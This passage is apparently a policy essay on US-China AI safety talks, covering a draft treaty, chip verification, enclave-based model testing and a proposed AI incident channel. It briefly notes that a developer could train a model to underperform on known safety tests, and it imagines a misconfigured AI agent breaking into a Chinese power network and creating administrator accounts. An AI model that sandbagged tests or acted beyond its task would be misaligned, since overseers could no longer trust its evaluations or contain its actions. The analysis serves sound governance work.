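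Neither country would have to share its core technology or its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. However, to agree on levels of risk, each would have to disclose what it considers dangerous, and Washington keeps its own benchmark for hacking ability secret. An agreement that only defined risk levels would leave little to cheat on. But if training had to stop at a certain level, that level would act as a limit, and a company could evade it by recording a serious event as a mild one. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed to outsiders. Washington may see that as a request for one-sided disclosure.

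MacCarthy and Schonander propose an exchange in which government specialists would start by discussing their pre-release tests of AI models. These tests would cover whether a model can help hackers, whether it can help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and whether its errors could badly damage critical infrastructure. The specialists would also discuss how to keep models inside safe environments. They would not discuss export controls or Chinese access to American models.

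Such an exchange needs no verification because neither government has made a promise it could break. One side could listen without contributing, but the other would notice after a few meetings and could stop coming. The greater danger is that specialists reveal too much, since a full description of a test also shows what the test would miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with research on verification, which evaders could use as a guide. Test questions about biological weapons may themselves be hazardous, but specialists could explain how they choose questions and score answers without sharing the questions.

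### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors has a nuclear precedent. Kissinger and Allison (2023) point out in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that Washington and Moscow told each other how they secured their weapons, because a thief in either country could have threatened both.

Each government could require its AI companies to guard their model weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. The companies could also screen customers and block dangerous requests. Siddiqui and colleagues found some agreement on preventing theft in documents from both countries. China's Tencent has described measures to protect weights, and a Chinese standards body wants companies to separate the computers that train models from those that serve customers. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that a subgroup of the official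 dialogue focus on non-state groups with strong hacking skills.

However, each government also suspects the other of wanting to steal models. American officials would probably discuss only general standards, because details of their security measures could help China steal American models. Cheating would also be hard to prove. If a criminal gang obtained a Chinese company's model, the US government could not easily tell whether the company had been careless or an official had helped.

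Guarding weights does nothing for models whose weights are already public. Chinese companies publish the weights of almost all their models, so a criminal can download one and try to strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless oppose using the talks to press China to stop, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry and the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish models too. They want the two countries to work together on making open models safer, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem. Until somebody solves it, a protocol that exempts open models will protect the public mainly from misuse of closed ones, and it will do less good as open models catch up.

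### From a leaders' conversation to a treaty

Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison proposed in 2023 that Biden and Xi discuss AI arms control in private, perhaps around that November's APEC summit in San Francisco. Each leader would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A joint group of scientists would advise on later talks. Formal negotiations would follow, as would, eventually, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

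The two presidents endorsed government talks that November, but no joint advisory group appears to have followed. The first step required little of either leader, since nobody can verify a private opinion. Kissinger and Allison wanted to move quickly because they thought restraints had to be in place before countries built AI into their defences. Time to do this is running out, as China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, The Straits Times reported.

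The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. An appendix describes a six-stage route to the treaty, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

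In the first stage, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, hospitals and election systems. This promise is broader than Sisson's rule, which concerns attacks that a machine starts by itself. The two countries would also begin tracking chips. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including what each system can do and where its data centres are, but not its weights. They would also notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only in the third stage. The treaty would take effect in the fourth stage, and the last two would be for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely.

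The treaty would measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so neither country could train a new model on that scale, let alone on the scale of a 2026 frontier model.

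The draft relies on intelligence agencies, protected whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites to detect violations. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, up to 20 times a year. But that decision requires consensus on a council whose first members would be the United States and China. As written, this seems to let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its satellites and spies.

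Scher and colleagues concede that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections could leak secrets and that the political will does not yet exist. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed a milder step in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urging the two governments to consider slowing frontier development. Within weeks, Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes". According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire thinks the modest results of the Washington summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

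### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Deleting a trained model would be harder to verify than destroying a missile, which is a large object that takes a factory to build. A model is a set of files, so a company that had promised to delete one could keep a copy on a few drives, and no search of its data centre would rule out a copy elsewhere.

Permitted and forbidden research can also look the same. An engineer who finds a way to train a model with fewer calculations may want to save electricity, but the same method lets a company train a more powerful model on the chips it has. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the treaty's limit would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing three years earlier. Their treaty would therefore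 restrict research as well as training.

To enforce that, they would have officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for two large governments to follow. But they admit that a handful of people trying a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

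AI also lacks a simple measure of power. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by tonnage, which was easy to understand and bore some relation to a ship's strength, but the size of an AI model is a poor guide to what it can do. This difficulty is central to the case that *AI Dialogue with China* makes for talking without signing anything. The paper, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, supports dialogue, crisis channels and voluntary norms because, unlike a binding limit, they would not hold American companies back if China did not reciprocate.

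R Street relies on two precedents. Japan withdrew from the naval treaty system in 1934 and built warships freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification, but that does not fit the naval case, because ships could be measured and Japan left openly. The biological case is closer to AI, because a laboratory working on vaccines can look much like one working on weapons. However, the convention had no inspection system, so its failure shows the danger of leaving a promise unchecked and does not show that inspections fail.

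The warning about withdrawal is harder to answer, because even perfect inspections cannot keep a country in a treaty. MIRI's draft would require a withdrawing country to give twelve months' notice and to remove its large groups of AI chips or make them unusable. But a government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

### Counting chips and data centres

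The best reply to R Street is that inspectors can count the hardware, even if they cannot measure capability. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few manufacturers make. The usual unit for counting them is the H100, a chip made by the American company NVIDIA. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so large data centres need transmission lines and substations that satellites can see. Inspectors can then visit the sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as feasible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

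Less intrusive methods are in development. In one, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls this method novel and non-invasive, and suggests that checks designed for export controls could also be used for future agreements.

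How well these methods work depends on the size of the site. The figures below are Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly groups of chips would reach their training limit and how much two kinds of monitoring would help a foreign government find the chips.

| Chips on the site (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Monitoring of electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
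| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No help |
| 100 | 117 days | No help | No help |
| 16 | 2 years | No help | No help |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, yet a satellite might miss it. Investigators would need sales records and informants to find such sites. The records have a large gap because smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to one estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that even the claim that outsiders can detect sites with 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis. It adds that researchers have done too little work on governments that actively hide their sites.

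Visits could also expose any military secrets held in a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors can enter them without seeing military facilities.

R Street is therefore too pessimistic about limits on very large training runs, because such runs depend on equipment that is hard to hide. But a count of chips does not show what they are computing, so it would do little to help enforce a ban on a line of research or confirm that a company had tested a model before releasing it.

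### Checking a promise to test for biological misuse

Suppose both governments promise that every frontier model will be tested for biological misuse before its release. American testers want to examine a Chinese company's model, and Chinese testers an American one. The companies will not hand over their weights, and the testers will not hand over their questions, which may be dangerous in themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also warns that a developer who knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so look harmless.

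A secure enclave offers a way round this. It is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything it works on, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses that number to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and outsiders can check the signature. The American test of a Chinese model might go like this:

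1. The two sides agree on a program that will ask the questions and score the answers, and both inspect its code.
2. They start the enclave, and each side checks from the fingerprint that it is running the agreed program.
3. The company sends in its weights and the testers send in their questions, both encrypted.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score, with a fingerprint of the weights.
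5. The two sides shut down the enclave, which destroys its encryption keys.
6. When the company releases the model, the testers check that it has the same fingerprint.

Most of this already works between friendly organisations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2024 trial run by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with real secrets, in which Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was given unpublished prompts on hazards that included biological and chemical weapons. Google did not see the prompts, and the outside testers, from the non-profit AVERI, did not see the model's weights. The model was small enough to run on one H100, whereas a frontier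 model would need many machines working together.

Rivals would object to several things that AVERI accepted. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped to verify the enclave's signature. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that the protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together. The trial used chips from two American companies, Intel and NVIDIA, so a Chinese company would have to trust that the US government could not make them cooperate. An American company would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Putting the machine in a third country would address only the risk from the cloud provider.

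The model's answers need protection too. AVERI's staff read Gemini's answers, but if American officials read a Chinese model's answers, they might see advice on making a pathogen. They could also use a large set of answers to train a copy of the model. Releasing only a score from the enclave would be safer, but both governments would then have to trust an automatic grader.

The final step is easy for a Chinese model with published weights, because the testers can download it, compare the fingerprints and repeat the test. It is much harder for a closed American model, because outsiders see only its answers. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes a public registry of enclave results that would let users confirm they are dealing with a model that passed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show mathematically that the model in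 use is the one that was tested, without revealing its weights. Producing such proofs for large language models still takes far too much computing, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

None of this would catch a model that its owner never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss systems kept from the public, such as one a government uses for cyberattacks. A promise about releases would not cover such systems anyway.

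Both governments would also need new domestic rules before they could make the promise. American companies submit models for government testing voluntarily. China's binding rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, as Zhao told The Indian Express, so they might not cover a model that a Chinese company released only abroad. The two governments could begin with models whose weights their companies intend to publish. Each government could record each model's fingerprint and score before release, and the other could check both afterwards without an enclave.

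## A communication channel for AI incidents

An AI model can pass its tests and still do damage after its release. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to establish an AI incident channel through which each government could warn the other when this happens. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which drew on Reuters. Neither government has published a design, but outside researchers have proposed several.

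### From detection to reply

The two governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the American think tank IAPS, Elmgren and Koh propose a definition. Under it, an incident occurs when an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and the danger to life or property is serious enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less accurate.

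The American proposal of September 2026 was for incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). This would cover different events from Elmgren and Koh's threshold. It would include an agent that copied submarine designs from a shipyard, even though nobody would be in immediate danger. It would leave out a faulty model that recommended the wrong drug doses in hundreds of hospitals, because the danger would be to patients and not to the state. Elmgren and Koh's threshold may also be too high for an early warning. A warning would help most while an agent that has got into a dam's computers has only read files, but at that point there is no emergency yet.

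Someone then has to notice the incident and report it, perhaps the company that runs the AI system or the owner of the network it has entered. American companies have disclosed several break-ins by their own agents, but Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). A government may therefore hear about an incident from the other country before it hears from one of its own companies.

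Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. The Chinese foreign ministry would run the other end with the internet regulator, or the regulator could lead so that messages reached technical staff sooner. Both sides would send notices voluntarily, which makes the channel easier to agree on but lets officials keep quiet about an embarrassing incident. The decision to send could also take hours if it had to go through each leader's office. One remedy would be to let duty officers send basic facts on their own authority and leave statements about blame to their superiors.

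A fixed form would save time and reduce translation errors. Elmgren and Koh recommend that the two governments adapt existing templates, such as one from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A first notice might need only these entries:

- when the incident began and whether it is continuing
- what kind of network or equipment it affects
- which AI system is involved, if the sender knows
- what the system has done so far
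- what the sender has done to stop it
- what the sender is asking the other government to find out or do

Elmgren and Koh would keep accusations out of the channel and handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. This makes sense once the facts are known, but in the first hours of an incident nobody may be able to tell an accident from an attack. The two governments would have to accept notices about unexplained events, or the channel would be unavailable when they most needed it.

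Someone must also be on duty whenever a message arrives. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so an office that kept normal working hours would miss much of the other country's day. Elmgren and Koh do not set a deadline for replies, but a few minutes to acknowledge a message and a few hours to send the first facts would make sense. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) endorse a text-based line on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. This would help a junior Chinese officer who is not authorized to say more.

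The reply then has to be believable. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. A guilty government would also deny responsibility, so a denial alone would be weak evidence. A denial would be more convincing if it included facts that the victim could check and that a spy would want to keep secret, such as a full list of the machines the agent had entered and the passwords it had taken. Even this would not be proof, because an intelligence agency might reveal one way into a network to protect another.

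### Three Cold War models

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet ambassador's recollection of handing urgent telegrams to a messenger and hoping he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the Western Union office. The hotline connected the two leaders directly by text, which gave them time to read a message carefully before answering. They used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, among other crises.

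A line between leaders suits AI incidents that might lead one of them to order an attack. Ruhl imagines an American military drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where Chinese commanders might mistake its behaviour for an attack. The American president could tell Xi that nobody had ordered the drone to act that way. An AI agent in the other country's nuclear warning network would also be a matter for the leaders. But the presidents could contribute little to an exchange about server addresses, and officials would be reluctant to wake one for an incident that might turn out to be harmless.

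American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required crews to keep a safe distance when watching the other navy's ships and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at those ships. Each side also had to give several days' warning of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents.

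This combination of rules and review suits recurring encounters, such as those between military drones. The two militaries could agree on how closely a drone may approach a crewed ship, then compare recordings once a year. An American government commission on AI proposed an agreement of this kind for autonomous systems, according to Ruhl. The United States and China already have a similar agreement for ships and aircraft, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Their officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review how the two sides had followed the rules for encounters that year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

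Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model their proposal on those maritime talks. They want a standing group that would define AI incidents, exchange information in quiet periods, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. Military and civilian cybersecurity officials would take part, along with company representatives. The group would be too slow to handle an emergency, but it could check afterwards whether warnings had reached the right office.

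The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to open in 1987, are the best match for most civilian AI incidents. Each capital has one, staffed around the clock. They exchange short messages in fixed formats, mainly the notifications that arms control agreements require. A diplomat directs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI version whose deputy director would come from CAISI. Its staff could deal with a commercial AI agent in a foreign network or the theft of a model's weights, and pass the case to their leaders if it began to look like an attack.

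Staff who only waited for emergencies would soon be out of practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* separates the routine exchange of information about flaws and threats from the reporting of incidents, and Elmgren and Koh want the US-Chinese channel to carry routine exchanges as well. The Russian and American centres stay in practice because they regularly send messages under treaties. The AI channel has no such treaty, so the two governments would need other reasons to use it regularly.

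### The calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. They added video calls to the defence hotline in 2015 and opened a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. Freeman, the Johns Hopkins scholar, and McFarland, a doctoral student at Princeton, find that Beijing readily negotiates such hotlines but rarely uses them in a crisis.

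In 1999 American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, and Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline also went unanswered. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, confirmed receiving American radio messages asking for the drone's return, then ignored them.

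When US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the top US military officer, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. Austin tried the defence line again in February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. China refused the call, and its defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". *A Crisis in Communication*, published by the Singapore research school RSIS, suggests that a quick call could have solved the problem. That seems optimistic, because the dispute had been public for days and the US secretary of state had cancelled a trip to Beijing over it.

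The defence line did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officers feared that Trump might attack China before the presidential election, and Milley used the line to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit track-two participants, who had passed these fears on to the Pentagon.

Freeman and McFarland offer several reasons for Beijing's reluctance. Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that make it safer for the United States to do things Beijing wants it to stop, such as sending military aircraft close to China. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain an advantage, so they may not want to end one quickly. Hu Bo of Peking University says China's military weakness relative to the United States makes it harder for Beijing to be as open as Washington. Beijing also wants to discuss what it considers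 the root of the trouble, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests.

The remaining reason is organisational, in that Chinese officials below the top may not speak to a foreign government until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. They could also be accused of foreign influence if they tried. Because political goodwill alone would not fix this, the restriction is the greatest obstacle to an AI channel that has to work within hours. A text line and a civilian host might help. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen.

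The "speeders" complaint could also apply to AI. American companies have caused most of the known incidents, and Chinese officials already question whether Washington regulates them properly. They might see the channel as a way for the United States to apologise for its companies' agents without restraining them.

In 2020 Beijing took the call because it wanted to know whether an attack was coming. In 1999 and 2001 Chinese people had already died, and Chinese leaders had little interest in an American explanation until they had decided how to react. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a warning about AI is more likely to get an answer if it comes before any harm is done.

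### An American agent in a Chinese power network

Suppose that at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday in January, an engineer at a Chinese power operator finds an unknown program creating administrator accounts on a maintenance server. The server is connected to the computers that control substations, though the program has not accessed those computers. Its traffic leads to rented machines in Oregon. It is 2 a.m. in Washington and 11 p.m. on Monday in San Francisco.

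The program is an AI agent run by a company in San Francisco. An employee gave it a hacking exercise and went home, unaware that a wrong setting had connected the agent to the internet. The agent has treated the power operator's server as part of the exercise. The company's logs contain the task and every command the agent has given, but nobody is reading them, and the US government does not know the agent exists.

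| Beijing time | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | The operator disconnects the server and tells the authorities, who do not know whether the intruder is elsewhere in the network. | The same, but a Chinese duty officer also sends Washington the times and server addresses, without alleging an attack. |
| 4:10 p.m. | Officials discuss whether to complain to the American embassy. | The American duty officer acknowledges the message and wakes a specialist at CAISI. |
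| 5:30 p.m. | Security agencies search other power companies for signs of a wider attack. | The firm that rents out the machines in Oregon identifies its customer. |
| 6 p.m. | The agent is still running. | The AI company stops the agent and saves its logs. |
| 7 p.m. | The foreign ministry complains to the embassy, which knows nothing. | Washington reports that a commercial agent was responsible, when it stopped and which machines it had entered. |
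| 9 p.m. | The White House asks its intelligence agencies, which truthfully deny involvement. | Chinese engineers are checking the American list against their own records. |
| Midnight | The employee arrives at work in San Francisco and finds the agent. | The two governments exchange further questions. |

After it is discovered, the agent runs for three more hours if the channel exists and nine if it doesn't. The existing defence line would not help, because calls on it require 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh.

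Without the channel, the scenario can go badly even if nobody lies. The intelligence agencies truthfully deny sending the agent, but they cannot say who did, and China has no reason to believe them. In those nine hours, Chinese investigators might also find an old American spying tool at another power company and conclude that it was connected to the agent.

In either version, the American government has to get all its information from companies. Only the AI company knows what task it set and what the agent did on each machine. The firm in Oregon knows who rented the computers, and the power operator knows what happened on its own network. A duty officer in Washington can pass on the Chinese addresses and send back the answers, but the channel will be only as fast as the companies' replies.

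With the channel, China can test the American account. If the company says it stopped the agent at 6 p.m., the agent's traffic should end then. If the company's list of compromised machines includes one that Chinese investigators had not found, the Americans have given away access that a spy would have wanted to keep. Sharing the agent's assigned task would also help, particularly if the task named an imaginary company and the logs showed that the agent had mistaken the power operator for it. Chinese officials might still suspect that someone had fabricated the logs afterwards.

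The better version also depends on people being willing to help. The firm in Oregon has to answer in the middle of the night, the AI company has to hand over its records before its lawyers have agreed on what to say, and the Chinese authorities have to admit to Washington that an intruder has reached a power network. If any of them refused, Beijing might get an acknowledgement but no further reply.

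### Companies, deception and speed

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Al-Sayed (2026) writes that the two countries could use the risk reduction centres as a template if they allow for the centres' limits as well as their merits. Short messages in a fixed format could make governments think through their procedures. But governments designed the centres to notify each other of their own actions, which they understood. With AI, companies have the information, and some of the year's hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed considers such a channel pointless unless governments also regulate these companies, and worries that it would draw attention away from failures that are the developer's responsibility.

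A channel could be useful even without new regulation. In the power case, it could cut six hours from the agent's run if the companies cooperated, but relying on their cooperation would be a mistake. Each government could require its companies to keep complete logs of what their agents do, name someone who answers the phone at night, and report any break-in abroad within an hour or so. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS, also regards the private sector as a missing part of the plan.

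Another objection is that a warning gives information to a rival. If China reports an intruder in a power network, American intelligence learns that someone can get in and how quickly the operator noticed. If the United States reports that an agent has escaped from a test, China learns what the agent can do. The reporting government can leave out the name of the power company and the flaw the agent used, but it has to include enough for the recipient to investigate. Each government would probably disclose the least about its most important networks.

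A government could also use the channel to deceive. If Chinese spies were caught in an American network, Beijing might blame a runaway commercial AI agent, and Washington might do the same if American spies were caught in China. A false warning could also send investigators to the wrong place. In 2022 Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, published an argument against new hotlines, saying that Beijing uses them to manipulate crises rather than solve them. Beijing's record of refusing calls fits that argument, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has lied over a hotline.

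The recipient can limit the damage from a false message by checking messages before relying on them. In the power case, the Chinese operator should keep the server disconnected whatever Washington says about the agent. A government that lied would also risk having its next honest warning ignored. It might take that risk once, for something important enough, so the channel should never be the only evidence that no attack is under way.

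The hardest objection to answer is that an incident could unfold too fast for a hotline to help. Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals include a military hotline for AI incidents, warned that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, according to The Straits Times. If one country's defensive software responds to an intrusion by attacking the computers it came from, and the other country's software strikes back, the exchange could be over before a duty officer opens the first message.

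A hotline cannot prevent that, so the two governments would need to agree on rules in advance, as their navies have for encounters at sea. Each could allow its defensive software to block traffic and disconnect machines but require a person to approve any attack on a computer abroad. After an exchange had ended, officials could use the channel to explain it before either government ordered a response. This would still be useful because people are supposed to make the gravest decisions, such as whether to retaliate with missiles.

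### From the 2024 proposal to the unfinished channel

In June 2024, three weeks after the Geneva talks, Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, wrote an article for the legal website Lawfare proposing an AI hotline. He said the two governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. He also wanted an agreement modelled on one from 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and certain planned missile launches. The AI version might require notice of large training runs and new military systems that use AI.

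After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Elmgren and Koh took up the idea and proposed a narrower design for incidents, with no enforceable commitments. They called the messages "notifications" because "reporting" sounded like regulation. They thought Beijing might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it had with earlier channels, unless it saw the same danger as Washington. There were signs that it did, since China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control".

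On 20 September Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-Chinese mechanism specifically for AI crises, and that it did not require the two countries to trust each other first. He wanted named contacts, emergency procedures and agreed categories of incident. Days later the two leaders agreed to establish the channel. The outside proposals resemble the official one, but there is no public evidence that Bessent's team took it from any of them.

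The agreement contains less than any of those proposals. The published texts include neither Ruhl's advance notices nor the post-incident reviews that Godek and Elmgren wanted, and they set no red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander had thought it unrealistic to expect the next phase of talks to produce a crisis mechanism with agreed limits on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

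Officials had expected to work out the details in Shenzhen in November. But Trump's trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By early December neither government had announced that the channel was open. They had not published a definition of an incident, named the offices at each end, set a time for replies or given companies a role.

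Bessent said in November that each side should be able to quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That would let Washington warn Beijing about an American agent, but it leaves open whether Beijing could use the channel to ask about an agent that Chinese engineers had found first, as in the power case.

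## Export controls, leverage and distrust

Bessent, the American official negotiating the incident channel, has also pushed for tighter limits on chip sales to China. On 16 November 2026, hours before he left for Asia to discuss AI risks with Chinese officials, the Commerce Department issued a rule that he had sought for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to use the advanced American chips on which they train their best models. Specialists disagree about whether such pressure helps bring about an agreement on AI safety or prevents one, and some Americans do not want an agreement at all.

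### McGuire's case for pressure

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, wants to combine talks with pressure. Before the May 2026 Beijing summit, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and will eventually have to cooperate to do it. But he says Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists, so it uses safety talks to seek technology. As evidence, he cites the Geneva meeting, where Chinese officials complained about export controls. As long as Chinese leaders think they can catch up, he expects them to refuse any limit that would prevent it. If they did accept one, he says, they would probably break it because they do not fear punishment.

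McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its controls and hope for goodwill, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or, as he prefers, close every loophole in its controls so that China falls further behind. He argues that if American AI were pulling further ahead and threatened China's security, Chinese leaders would want limits on it and would accept limits on their own models in return. They would then comply for fear that Washington, with its better models, would catch them cheating. Until then, he would limit any dialogue to safety and exclude export controls.

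By his figures, China was eight months behind and would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. Much tighter controls could extend that lag to 18 or 24 months.

China's nuclear history supports only half of this argument. As a full test ban approached in the 1990s, China was behind and resisted a halt to its testing, as McGuire would expect. But it hurried through its remaining tests and signed the ban only after finishing them.

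### How far behind China is

The eight-month figure matches an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre. CAISI gave models the same tests and estimated each one's ability from the questions it answered correctly. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, it looked only two months behind.

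Much of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not featured, some of them not public. DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent on a well-known set of science questions, against 96 for OpenAI's newest model, but 44 against 78 on CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language. When the leading models all do well on a test, a gap of a few points can hide months of work. This helps explain why reports of near parity keep appearing alongside estimates of a long lead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gave the gap as 2.7 percent in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar figure in October, based on a single benchmark.

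In July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) in response to the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that beat its American rivals at one kind of programming. British and American government testers then assessed its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That one success may matter more for safety talks than the average, because criminals could do harm with a model that is weaker than the best available.

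Most estimates of the gap in months are close to McGuire's starting point. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In early December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the gap at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the gap could grow to nine, because Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips and American companies are getting better at stopping others from copying their models' outputs.

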